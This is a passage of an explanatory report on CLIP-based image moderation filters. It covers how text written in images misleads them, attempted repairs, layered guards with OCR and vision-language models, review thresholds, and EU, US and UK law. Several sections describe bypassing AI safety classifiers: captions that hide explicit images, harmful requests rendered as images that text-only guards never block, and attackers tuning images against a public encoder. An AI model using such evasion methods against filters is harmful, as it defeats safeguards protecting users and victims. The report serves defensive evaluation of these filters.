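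This test resembles moderation more than naming a lamp does. On ISIC2019, the model must use subtle visual differences to choose between "benign" and "malignant", as a filter chooses between acceptable and violating. But the paper reports only accuracy, without separating missed cancers from false alarms.

### What a filter loses when CLIP stops reading

An encoder that ignores text can't use it as evidence. Hufe and colleagues measured this loss by having CLIP choose the right word from a list for pictures of words in the IIIT5K dataset. Dyslexify lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the encoder and the length of the list. ViT-L's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5% with the shorter list.

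The repaired encoders are therefore worse at reading text, but they can still read some of it. After the random-direction repair, ViT-L still labeled 21.2% of the RTA-100 photographs with the written word instead of the object, down from 39.0%. A filter with such an encoder would detect offensive words less reliably, and a caption could still mislead it.

Stable Diffusion's checker caught some of the offensive words in Kumar and colleagues' test, and a repair could remove that protection. In the toy model, a repair lowers the text weight w. The next table shows the effect on three images when w falls from 1 to 0.25, with a threshold of 0.22. The first two images are the earlier examples. In the third, the similarity to a sexual concept is 0.10 for the scene and 0.30 for the insult on the sign.

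| Image | Before the repair | After the repair | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit photograph, unrelated caption | 0.205 (passes) | 0.245 (flagged) | Flag |
| Lipstick advertisement, "nude" | 0.297 (flagged) | 0.189 (passes) | Pass |
| Panda holding a sign with a sexual insult | 0.283 (flagged) | 0.170 (passes) | Flag |

The repair corrects the first two decisions but gets the third wrong, because a lower w reduces the scores of both the advertisement and the panda. Liu and colleagues' switch has the same problem, because it suppresses the heads on images where they respond strongly, including images with an offensive word.

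An operator could run both the original and repaired encoders and flag an image if either one's score exceeds the threshold. This would catch the explicit photograph and the panda's sign, but it would block the advertisement again.

Whether a repair raises recall overall depends on what people upload. Suppose it increases recall from 60% to 80% on violating pictures that happen to contain text, and lowers it from 40% to 15% on images in which only the words break the rules. If s is the share of the second kind among all violating images with text, then

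change in recall = 0.20 (1 − s) − 0.25 s = 0.20 − 0.45 s

With these invented numbers, the repair helps if s is below about 44%. It would probably be well below that for a nudity filter on a photography site, but might be above it for a hate filter on a site full of memes.

None of the four papers compared here measured this trade-off on a safety filter or tested its repair on sexual, violent or hateful images. Hufe and colleagues offer their encoders for safety-critical uses where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading it, and warn against using them where reading helps. Content moderation fits both descriptions, because misleading text can defeat a filter but some images break the rules only through their words. An operator considering a repair should test the filter before and after the change, using the matched copies from the previous section and a separate set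 of images whose only violation is in the words.

### What the repairs leave open

Dyslexify protects only the class token, so information about the text remains in the patch tokens. Protecting the class token is enough for the filters described earlier, because the embedding they use comes from that token. Many VLMs pass the patch tokens to their language model, so a repaired encoder may do little to protect these VLMs.

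Liu and colleagues tried a stronger version on three families of VLMs, setting the selected heads' output to zero for every token. They tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. On the easiest set, Gemma-3 12B's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.3% and Qwen3-VL 8B's from 74.1% to 75.8%, while the InternVL3.5 models barely changed. In Gemma-3 12B, suppressing randomly chosen heads worked about as well on two of the three sets. Operators who use a VLM as a moderator can't expect much from this kind of fix.

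Adaptive tests are missing too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone might find text that works through heads their method leaves on. Hufe and colleagues add that knowing which heads carry text could help an attacker design images that activate those heads more strongly. For the switch, testers could also check whether any misleading text leaves the selected heads below their thresholds.

All three papers on the head-based repairs used OpenCLIP encoders, so the repairs are also untested on the best-known filter, Stable Diffusion's checker. That checker runs on OpenAI's own ViT-L/14, which did much worse than OpenCLIP's version on the handwritten notes in *SCAM*. The checker's operators would have to search for the heads again in that encoder, and the gains might be larger or smaller than those in the tables.

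## Adding a text reader, a second model or a human reviewer

An encoder that responds less to written words is harder to mislead, but it also catches fewer images that break the rules through their words. An operator can reduce this conflict by giving the words and the picture to separate tools. A layered filter built this way has five steps:

1. A text detector finds out whether the image contains words, and where.
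2. OCR software extracts the words, and a text classifier judges them.
3. The CLIP filter judges a copy of the picture with the words masked.
4. A VLM judges the picture and the words together.
5. A person decides when the earlier steps disagree.

The table shows the likely verdicts on five images from earlier sections, assuming that each tool does its own job well.

| Image | Words alone | Picture, words masked | Both together | Correct decision |
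|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit photograph, unrelated caption | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Lipstick advertisement, "nude" | Possibly flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Panda holding a sign with a sexual insult | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Skunk, "You smell like this" | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Street scene that forms a hateful symbol | No words found | Pass | Usually pass | Flag |

The hidden symbol gets past every automatic step. Catching it takes an extra check on a blurred copy, which may cause many false blocks.

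### Finding and reading the words

T-MARS showed that detecting text takes much less computation than reading it. Images in which the detector finds no text can skip reading and masking and go straight to the CLIP filter. If the detector misses a caption, that caption can still mislead CLIP. Faint lettering and handwriting are the most likely to be missed.

A classifier that accepts only text can't check the words in users' images, even if an operator already runs it on their posts. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested this with guards, which are classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot. They sent 100 harmful requests as typed text and then as pictures of that text. WildGuard blocked all 100 typed requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the pictures. Both guards accept only text, so the pictures never reached them. They also blocked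 none of the harmless requests sent as pictures, so an operator who looked only at false blocks would have missed the failure.

OCR addresses this gap by extracting the words in an image so that a text classifier can check them. This approach still misses badly drawn words and words that are offensive only alongside a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues add that such a pipeline slows the service down.

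An operator should test the classifier on the text that the OCR software extracts, including its mistakes. Detoxify would have scored 100% on typed transcripts of ToxicBench's offensive words, but it scored 90.8% on the text that OCR extracted from FLUX's images. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar but larger gap with WildGuard, which blocked 98 out of 100 plain requests but only 28 to 30 when the same requests were disguised as programming or logic problems.

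Text classifiers also cause false blocks. One that receives only the word "nude", for example, can't distinguish a lipstick shade from a reference to nudity. In the same study, WildGuard's results imply that it blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 78 of 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 1 and 10. These figures show how much the choice of classifier matters, but they aren't estimates for an image filter, because captions differ from chatbot requests.

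### Masking the words

The third step covers the words and runs the CLIP filter on the rest of the picture. In the toy model, this sets the text weight w to zero, so the filter flags the explicit photograph and passes the lipstick advertisement. The operator can keep the existing encoder but should check the thresholds on masked copies, because covering the words may shift the scores a little.

The mask has to make the words unreadable. In the *QuISE* experiment with two VLMs, deleting misleading text or changing its meaning restored most of the lost accuracy. Mild changes to the text's appearance, such as a partial blur, lower contrast or a different font, raised accuracy only from 57.1% to 64.6%.

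*QuISE* proposes replacing the text in an image instead of deleting it. The defence makes two copies of the image, each with different words unrelated to the picture or the question. If the VLM gives the same answer for both copies, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original image. Across four VLMs, this corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that the misleading text had caused and made at most 1.1% of the correct answers wrong. In 9,006 predictions on ordinary photographs where the model didn't need to read anything, it changed no correct answers to wrong ones.

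Comparing the two copies is meant to protect text that matters. If the question is what a street sign says, the model gives different answers for the two copies, and the system keeps the original answer. On questions that required reading, one of the VLMs kept about 80% of its usual score with this method, but only 40% when the system relied on a single edited copy.

This safeguard would probably fail in moderation, where the answer is only "safe" or "unsafe". Replacing the insult on the panda's sign with a different harmless word in each of two copies produces two harmless pictures. The VLM would call both safe, and the system would overturn a correct flag. A "safe" verdict on the masked picture should therefore never cancel a flag from the step that judges the words.

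Masking requires an edited copy of every image with text, and *QuISE* also needs at least two more answers from the VLM. Masking can also hide evidence, because a caption printed across a wound or a naked body covers part of what the filter has to judge. If the caption fills the image, almost nothing is left to judge.

### Judging the words and the picture together

Only a model that processes both the image and its text can tell the skunk from the rose. GPT-4V had the best overall score among the vision-language models (VLMs) in UnsafeBench, but it was slow and expensive. Developers have since built smaller VLMs specifically for moderation.

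*ShieldGemma 2* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2025) describes a four-billion-parameter safety model that takes an image and a written policy. The model predicts whether the image violates the policy, and the software converts the likelihoods of "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1. An operator can set a threshold on that score, as with a CLIP filter.

On Google's own test images, ShieldGemma 2 had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 89.7% for sexual content, for an F1 score of 88.6%. On UnsafeBench images that Google had relabelled to fit its policies, the F1 score was 64.2%. ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4.1% of the acceptable images in the violence category, compared with 37.5% for GPT-4o mini, and 11.3% in the dangerous content category. In the later test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, ShieldGemma caught only about a fifth of the sexually explicit images.

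The ShieldGemma Team also states that harm arising from the combination of a picture and overlaid text is outside ShieldGemma 2's scope. An operator who added the detector to catch the skunk meme would be using it for a task its developers exclude.

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built SafeVision on the open InternVL2.5 models. SafeVision also takes a written policy, so an operator can add a category without retraining it. It can return a label alone or with an explanation. It classified 92.0% of the images in one test set correctly and 91.3% in another, compared with 83.4% and 75.8% for GPT-4o.

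The 92.0% comes from a collection that probably leaves out difficult cases. Xu and colleagues built it from LAION-400M images that four VLMs all assigned to the same harmful category. One of the four was a version of InternVL2.5 that also serves as a base for SafeVision. Images that confuse such models were therefore less likely to be included. The 91.3% is better evidence because people labelled those 2,863 images, although more than three quarters were AI-generated. Neither collection has a category for misleading text.

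#### Speed and brittleness

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) introduces ResponseGuard, which gives only a score, and compares it with GuardReasoner-VL, which reasons first. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, plus 88 milliseconds for an image, while GuardReasoner-VL took about ten seconds.

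The table applies these times to a million images processed one after another, at an invented price of $1 per hour for a graphics processor. The papers' timings may not be directly comparable. Xu and colleagues give about 300 milliseconds for SafeVision in their text but under 100 milliseconds in a figure, and the table uses the slower time.

| Guard | Time per image | Total time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
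| ResponseGuard | 0.16 seconds | 43 hours | $43 |
| SafeVision | 0.3 seconds | 83 hours | $83 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 10 seconds | 117 days | $2,800 |

ResponseGuard is mainly meant to screen an assistant's written replies, and on that task it slightly outperformed the slower GuardReasoner-VL (an F1 score of 77.3% against 76.6%). Images were harder for both. On a set of harmful images, GuardReasoner-VL scored 70.9% and ResponseGuard 65.5%. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a larger guard made for images, missed almost everything in the same set and scored 0.48%. ResponseGuard's main problem with images was false alarms, since its average precision fell from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on images, while its recall fell by only about five points.

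GuardReasoner-VL's reasoning may contribute little to its image verdicts. When Na regenerated the reasoning, only 7.8% of those verdicts changed. Just 6% of the model's attention was on the image when it gave a verdict, although low attention alone doesn't prove that the image had no effect.

#### What "largely patched" means

Zhang and colleagues report that simple attacks using text in images have "largely been patched" on leading closed models. They measured how often models gave a harmful reply to a request shown as a picture of text, compared with the same request typed, and not how well the models work as moderators. Across eight comparisons, the rate for pictures ranged from 13 points lower to 4 points higher than the rate for typed text, and it was lower in five. The closed models in the study included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were no longer leading models by August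 2026.

This test measures whether a model can read a harmful request and refuse it, but a moderator has to judge a picture correctly even when its caption is false and asks for nothing. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily teach it to doubt captions.

*QuISE* shows that a model can handle one kind of misleading text well and another poorly. GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered 99% of questions about the sticky-note photographs in *SCAM* despite the misleading words, but only 54.8% on a set where a vision-language model had written misleading text to suit each picture. The newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 also changed many of their verdicts on AI-generated images when Lee and colleagues added false captions.

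### How much a second detector adds

A second detector reduces missed harm only if it catches images that the first one misses. Kumar and colleagues' results for FLUX show how much depends on this. Stable Diffusion's checker missed 53.6% of the images with offensive words, and the combination of OCR and Detoxify missed 9.2%. If a filter flags an image whenever either detector does, an image gets through only when both miss it. If the misses are independent, the share that gets through is

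0.536 × 0.092 = 0.049, or 4.9%

However, the two detectors' misses may not be independent. Out of 1,000 such images, the text pipeline misses 92 and the checker misses 536. The published results give only these totals, so the share that gets past both could be anywhere from 0%, if the checker catches all 92, to 9.2%, if it misses them all. In the latter case, the checker would add nothing except false blocks.

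It is probably above 4.9%. Both detectors did best on images from FLUX and worst on those from Stable Diffusion XL, which suggests that badly drawn words are hard for both. However, CLIP may recognise some misspelt words from their overall appearance when Detoxify can't.

Adding a text pipeline also increases false blocks. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 2% of acceptable uploads and the pipeline wrongly flags 3% (both rates are invented). A filter that blocks anything either one flags would block 5% of acceptable uploads if they flag different images, and 3% if the pipeline also flags every image the checker wrongly flags. Requiring both to flag an image before blocking it reduces false blocks but misses far more harmful images.

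| Rule | Missed harm if independent | Possible range | False blocks if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either detector flags | 4.9% | 0–9.2% | 4.9% | 3–5% |
| Flag only if both flag | 57.9% | 53.6–62.8% | 0.06% | 0–2% |

#### Choosing a detector that fails on different images

Suppose a CLIP filter misses 200 of 1,000 violating images. Detector A misses 150, including 140 that the CLIP filter also misses. Detector B misses 250, including 60 that the CLIP filter also misses. Adding A would leave 140 violating images undetected, while adding B would leave 60. B is the better addition even though it misses more images on its own, provided it doesn't wrongly block too many acceptable ones. An operator should compare detectors on the images that the existing filter misses.

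The correlation r between two detectors' misses summarises the overlap. If the detectors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the violating images, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + r √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

If two detectors each miss 20% of cases and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss 4%. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five language models on 500 calculation problems and found that which problems one model got right correlated with which ones another got right, at between 0.38 and 0.65. With correlations like these, the two detectors would both miss between 10% and 14%. The second detector would still help, but much less than if the misses were uncorrelated.

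Taking a vote among several models can give worse results than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Neither study tested image filters, so their numbers only illustrate the problem.

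Operators also need to record each layer's decisions separately, or they may not notice that a layer does nothing. One of Zhang and colleagues' systems refused all 100 harmful requests sent as pictures when its guard could see images, and 91 when its guard could only read text. The image guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals, but the text-only guard produced none of the 91, which all came from the chatbot behind it. With a more permissive chatbot, the two text-only guards let through harmful replies about 60% of the time, almost as often as with no guard. The image guard reduced this to 2%.

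#### Two filters on one encoder

Q16, the safety checker and a linear probe can all run on the same CLIP embedding, so adding a second filter takes almost no extra computation. But none of them can use information that CLIP has lost, so if two images have the same embedding, each filter must give them the same result.

In the toy model, one caption can defeat two such filters at once. An unrelated caption with w = 1 hides the explicit photograph from the checker. Suppose a probe runs on the same embedding, the picture contributes 0.50 to its score, and its constant is −0.40. Without the caption, the score is 0.10 and the probe flags the photograph. The caption divides the picture's contribution by √2, which reduces it to about 0.35. If the words contribute nothing themselves, the score becomes 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05, and the probe misses the photograph too.

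*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) examines image and text classifiers adapted from existing models and reports that errors in the existing models carry over to the adapted ones. A second filter on the same encoder can still cover another type of harm, as Q16 does beside a nudity filter, but it adds little protection against misleading words in an image.

A VLM doesn't necessarily solve this, because it may contain the same encoder. The LLaVA models tested in *SCAM* all used one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders. ShieldGemma 2 is built on Gemma 3, which uses a SigLIP encoder. SigLIP was more resistant than CLIP to the handwritten notes, but it is trained in a similar way, so it may share some of CLIP's failures.

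Na suggests that frozen image encoders, which developers leave unchanged while training the rest of a guard, may explain why both ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL struggle with images. He didn't test this by retraining an encoder, and adding a trainable visual component to his own guard didn't improve its overall results. The operator can check for shared failures more directly by running both filters on the matched copies described earlier and counting the pictures where the same added text defeats both.

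### Sending disagreements to a person

A human reviewer can recognise a lipstick advertisement or understand a joke that the automatic steps misclassify. Most uploads are acceptable, so the cost of review depends mostly on how often those steps give conflicting results for acceptable images.

Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 10,000 contain offensive words like those in the FLUX test. Suppose also that it runs both the checker and the text pipeline, with the error rates above, and that their errors are independent. The two would disagree on about 5,300 of the violating images and 48,300 of the acceptable ones. At 30 seconds each, reviewing these 53,600 images would take about 447 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 per hour, that would cost roughly $8,900, far more than it would cost to run SafeVision on all million images. Reviewers would also see about nine acceptable images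 for every violating one, which can make it hard to stay attentive.

About 490 other violating images would get past both detectors, and a reviewer who receives only the images the detectors disagree on would never see them. Reviewing a random sample of the images that passed every step would help the operator estimate how many such images there are.

An operator can also choose images for review using a guard's confidence instead of disagreement. When Na set aside the half of the images on which ResponseGuard was least confident, the guard's error rate fell from 20.1% to 8.4% on the rest. But sending half of all uploads to people would be far too expensive for most services, so a slower model might have to review them instead. The method also needs a guard that gives intermediate scores when it is uncertain. GuardReasoner-VL gave almost exactly 0 or 1 for 99.8% of its scores, which leaves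 an operator little basis for choosing which verdicts to check.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and even the researchers who checked the hateful illusions needed help to see many of the messages. A review screen could show the extracted words and a small, blurred copy beside each image. Human review also takes time and money, and Xu and colleagues point out that repeated exposure to disturbing images can harm moderators' mental health.

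## Deciding what a CLIP filter may decide alone

A CLIP filter produces a score, and the operator decides what happens when that score crosses the threshold. Depending on that decision, a mistaken flag on a holiday photograph could move it up a reviewer's queue or send the police to the home of the parent who took it. How much of the response an operator should automate therefore depends on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it.

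### Weighing the two errors

Let p be the chance that a flagged image really breaks the rules. Acting on an acceptable image does harm B, and failing to act on a violating one does harm M. Acting on the flag does less harm on average than ignoring it if

(1 − p) B < p M, or equivalently p > B / (B + M)

If a wrong blur does a ninth of the harm of a missed violation, the operator should blur whenever p is above 10%. If wrongly removing a post does as much harm as leaving a bad one up, p must be above 50% for removal. If a wrong suspension does nine times the harm of a missed violation, p must be above 90% for suspension.

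In the earlier example of a million uploads, the filter flagged 28,800 images, of which 9,000 broke the rules, so p was 31%. That is high enough to justify the blur, but not the removal or the suspension. Nobody can measure B and M precisely, but writing down rough values makes an operator decide how much a false block matters.

The 31% is an average, and p may be much lower for images with text. Suppose alarming words raise the share of acceptable images that the filter flags from 2% to 7%, while the share of violations and the recall stay the same. Then p is only about 11% for images with those words. An operator should calculate p separately for images with and without text before automating decisions based on the score.

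### Six uses of a score

| Use | What a wrong flag does | Can the operator undo it? | Role of the CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a review queue | A person checks an acceptable image sooner | Yes | May act alone |
| Blurring an image | Viewers have to click to see it | Yes | May act alone |
| Blocking a generated picture | The user has to try again | Mostly | May block alone, but a low score can't clear a picture |
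| Removing a user's post | The user loses an audience, and perhaps a sale | Partly | Needs a second check |
| Suspending an account | The user loses contacts, files or a business | Partly | Should only inform a person |
| Reporting to the police | An innocent person faces an investigation | No | Should only inform a person |

Ranking is the safest use as long as reviewers eventually reach the whole queue. If they only have time for the top tenth, a low score effectively allows the image, and a caption that lowers the score can keep reviewers from ever seeing a violent picture. Reviewers should also check a random sample from the bottom, and user-reported images should bypass the ranking.

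An adult viewer can reveal a blurred image with one click. On a children's account that offers no way to reveal the image, blurring has the same effect as removal and needs the same second check.

When a filter wrongly blocks a generated picture, the user can usually change the request and try again, and nobody else loses anything they made. The operator can therefore accept more false blocks than a social network can, although a clinic trying to illustrate a breast examination may never get its picture. Letting a harmful picture through, such as a realistic nude of a classmate, can be far worse. The CLIP score may therefore be enough to block a picture, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

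Restoring a wrongly removed post doesn't fully undo the harm, since a news photograph may have lost its audience by then. The second check should not run on the same encoder, because one caption could mislead both checks. If the image may show real abuse, the operator can hide it during the check, because copies can spread within minutes.

#### Why flags shouldn't add up to a suspension

Some services suspend an account after a fixed number of violations. Suppose the limit is three and the filter wrongly flags 2% of acceptable images. If a clinic posts 200 acceptable images and the errors are independent, it has about a 76% chance of reaching the limit without breaking a rule.

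The filter's errors on one user's images often share a cause. A cosmetics shop that prints "nude" on every picture of a lipstick may be flagged each time, and the number of flags would look like persistent misconduct. Before suspending an account, a person should look at the flagged images and at how many acceptable ones the account has posted.

#### Why a score can't support a police report

Illegal images are so rare on most services that even an accurate filter flags mostly legal ones. Suppose 10 of a million uploads show child sexual abuse, and a filter flags nine of them and 0.1% of the rest. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,009 flagged images are illegal.

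Raising the threshold may not help much. Most of the known abuse images in LAION-5B scored above 0.99 on LAION's detector, but legal pornography may score just as high. A match with a child-protection organisation's hash list is much stronger evidence, because someone there has already assessed the image. An image with a high CLIP score should go quickly to trained staff who can lawfully view it and will decide whether to report it.

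### What the law requires of platforms

#### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a service that hosts users' content to send a user a statement of reasons when it removes, hides or demotes their post because the post is illegal or breaks the service's rules. Under Article 17, the statement must include the facts, the law or rule that the service applied, and the ways to challenge the decision. The service must also disclose whether it used automated tools to find the post or make the decision. Blurring a post restricts its visibility, so it may require a statement too.

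Online platforms also send these statements to a public database, which *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed. An operator has to know which category triggered the flag to write an accurate statement, and someone who ran Stable Diffusion's checker without its list of concepts could not have known that.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about a decision, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and a platform can't decide them by automated means alone. The Act therefore allows a filter to remove a post without human involvement, but not to decide the appeal on its own. Article 23 requires a platform to warn users who frequently post manifestly illegal content before suspending them. The platform must then assess each case individually, taking into account the share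 of the user's posts that are illegal.

Article 18 requires a host to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The Act doesn't specify whether a classifier's score raises such suspicion, which is another reason to have staff review high-scoring images quickly.

Services must also publish a report at least once a year, and the European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the report's contents. Micro and small enterprises must still provide the statement of reasons, but they are exempt from the reports and the rules on complaints unless they run a very large platform.

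An operator can't get the error rate by counting successful appeals. In the earlier example, the filter wrongly blocked 19,800 images. Suppose the senders appeal 5% of those blocks and reviewers reverse 90% of the blocks appealed. That gives 891 reversals, or 3% of all blocked images, although 69% of the blocks were wrong. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* similarly argues that the counts of automated actions in Meta's reports can't reveal mistakes, because identifying a mistake takes human judgement. To measure the error rate, an operator needs people to label random samples of both blocked and allowed images.

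EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing intimate images, which Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Manipulated images of eight were live at the time. The other cases include leftover search results and pages that link a politician's portrait to an AI tool. Most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites, so better filters on large platforms would not reach it.

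#### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for people to request the removal of intimate images of themselves published without their consent. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A valid request includes a signature, enough information to locate the image, a statement of good-faith belief that the person did not consent, and contact details.

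The duty covers public services that mainly host users' content and those that regularly publish such images. It excludes email and broadband providers. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, even against non-profits.

The 48 hours start with the request, whatever the filter's score. A platform should never reject a request because the image scored below its threshold, since a caption in the image may have lowered the score. The filter also can't determine whether the person consented.

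CLIP is also a poor tool for finding copies of an image, because adding a caption moves the image's embedding. The caption changes the file's hash too. A captioned copy may fall outside the duty to look for "identical" copies, though it harms the person shown just as much. Perceptual hashes are designed to tolerate small changes and may find more of these copies.

The Act protects a platform from claims over removing an image in good faith when circumstances make it apparent that the image was published unlawfully. It doesn't require an appeal for the person who posted the image. Platforms therefore have a reason to remove doubtful images, and an operator who wants to know how many acceptable images are removed as a result has to count them on its own initiative.

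#### The Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it, and let users complain about removals. The regulator, Ofcom, recommends measures in its codes of practice. Shultz and colleagues write that newly enacted UK rules also require platforms to remove AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours. They mention this only in passing, so an operator with UK users should check the rule's scope and start date, as well as the current codes, before relying on this outline.

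### What the law requires of image generators

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, and both took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

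The main legal responsibility falls on providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market or into service. A provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to produce such material. It also breaks the law if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A company that offers an image generator under its own name is probably a provider, even if it built the service on someone else's model.

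The ban applies to deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use an AI system, only when they use the system for the purpose of making such material, so it doesn't cover accidental generation. A platform that only filters users' uploads generates nothing, so the ban doesn't apply to its filter.

The law's introduction lists content classification and filtering as possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, restricting use and responding to reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, taking into account foreseeable ways around them. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) suggests that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

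A provider relying only on a CLIP filter might struggle too. Researchers have shown since 2021 that text in images can mislead CLIP, so an authority could reasonably call the problem foreseeable. Test results on matched copies of images, with and without text, would help show that the provider had dealt with it. A filter that users can switch off by changing a line of code would probably do little to help the provider's case.

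Nudity is also a broader category than what the law bans. A nudity score doesn't show whether the person is identifiable or has consented, and the ban doesn't cover cartoons or many other nude pictures. Blocking every nude picture goes further than the law requires, which may be sensible for a general service but not for a medical one.

Adding a text heading to an existing intimate image doesn't count as manipulation under this ban, as long as it doesn't increase the exposure. But the heading might cause a CLIP filter to miss the image, and publishing the image without consent may break other laws.

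Testing whether a generator complies with requests for child sexual abuse material is lawful only where national law provides a defence. A provider should get legal advice before attempting such a test.

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so its view of adequate safeguards may still change.

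Neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor the new EU bans require operators to test how a filter handles text in images. The Digital Services Act requires indicators of accuracy but no such test, and UK operators would need to check Ofcom's codes for one. An operator can therefore publish a lawful error rate without having measured how a caption in an image affects the filter.

### What to record and when to test again

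For every automatic decision, the operator should store the score, threshold, category, filter version and whether the image contained text. An operator that later discovers a fault can use these records to find the affected posts and restore them. The next table lists the records to keep about the filter as a whole.

| What to record | When to test again |
|---|---|
| The encoder, its version and a hash of its weights | After any change, including a supplier's update |
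| How the software resizes and crops images | After any change |
| Thresholds, concepts and trained classifiers | After any change |
| Recall and false-block rate with no text, neutral text and misleading text | When the policy changes, or users begin posting in a new language or style |
| Decisions reversed on appeal, for images with and without text | When reversals rise in either group |
| The share of images with text among those that users report | When the share rises suddenly |

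Images that users report after the filter has allowed them are an early sign of missed harm. If a share p₀ of them normally contains text and n arrive each week, chance alone will rarely push the share above

p₀ + 3 √(p₀ (1 − p₀) / n)

With p₀ = 30% and n = 400, the limit is about 37%. If the reports were independent, the weekly figure would exceed this limit by chance about once in 14 years. They often aren't independent, because many people may report the same meme, so the operator should count near-identical images once.

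A rise above the limit can have several causes. If text has become equally common among all uploads, memes may be more popular, though the filter's recall may still have fallen. If text has become more common only among the reported images, people may have found words that get past the filter. In either case, the operator should test the filter again and have someone look at the new images.

User reports reveal almost nothing about false blocks, so operators also have to look at appeals and regular samples of blocked images. The whole test is worth repeating every few months even if nothing has triggered it, because a slow change may never cross a weekly limit. Until a retest is finished, operators can restrict which actions the score triggers without review, for example by blurring images and sending them to reviewers instead of removing them.

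To find out whether wrong flags fall mainly on one group, an operator may need data about ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, which EU law protects strictly. The Digital Omnibus on AI allows, but doesn't require, providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias that is likely to endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They may use it only if other data, including synthetic data, can't serve the purpose, and they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards.

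### Whether to publish the thresholds

Publishing a filter's thresholds lets outsiders check the operator's claims. Rando and colleagues could find the gaps in Stable Diffusion's safety checker because its code, weights and thresholds were public, even though its developers had withheld the words for the concepts it blocks.

Publishing the encoder, concepts and thresholds also helps people who want to get harmful images past the filter. They can test as many images as they like on their own computers, where the operator can't notice or limit their attempts. They can already do this with a filter that anyone can download, so keeping its thresholds secret protects little. Secrecy protects more when the filter runs only on the operator's servers, but not indefinitely, because people can estimate a threshold by observing which images the service blocks.

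Knowing the exact encoder may help such people more than knowing the threshold. With the encoder, they can calculate scores and see which changes lower them, even if they don't know the threshold. A threshold of 0.22 is of little use to someone who can't calculate the scores.

The public mostly needs to know which categories the filter covers and leaves out, its error rates on images with and without text, the size and date of the test, and which decisions a person checks. An operator can publish all of this without revealing which words best defeat the filter. It can then give the encoder version, the thresholds and the test images to auditors or researchers who agree to keep them confidential.

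Confidential checks need someone to carry them out. Zornetta (2026) writes that critics have long seen platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and she considers the independent audits in Article 37 of the Digital Services Act an important answer to unverifiable claims. But that article covers only very large platforms and search engines, which pay for their own audits. Standard report formats don't guarantee good data either. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) evaluated the reports of the eight largest social platforms in the EU after the Commission had harmonised them, and described the result as "disarranged".

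A small service with no auditor could invite a university or a child-protection organisation to test a private copy of its filter and publish the findings, including the failures. If no outside group will do this, the service has a stronger reason to publish its thresholds, because users otherwise have only the operator's word that the filter works as described.
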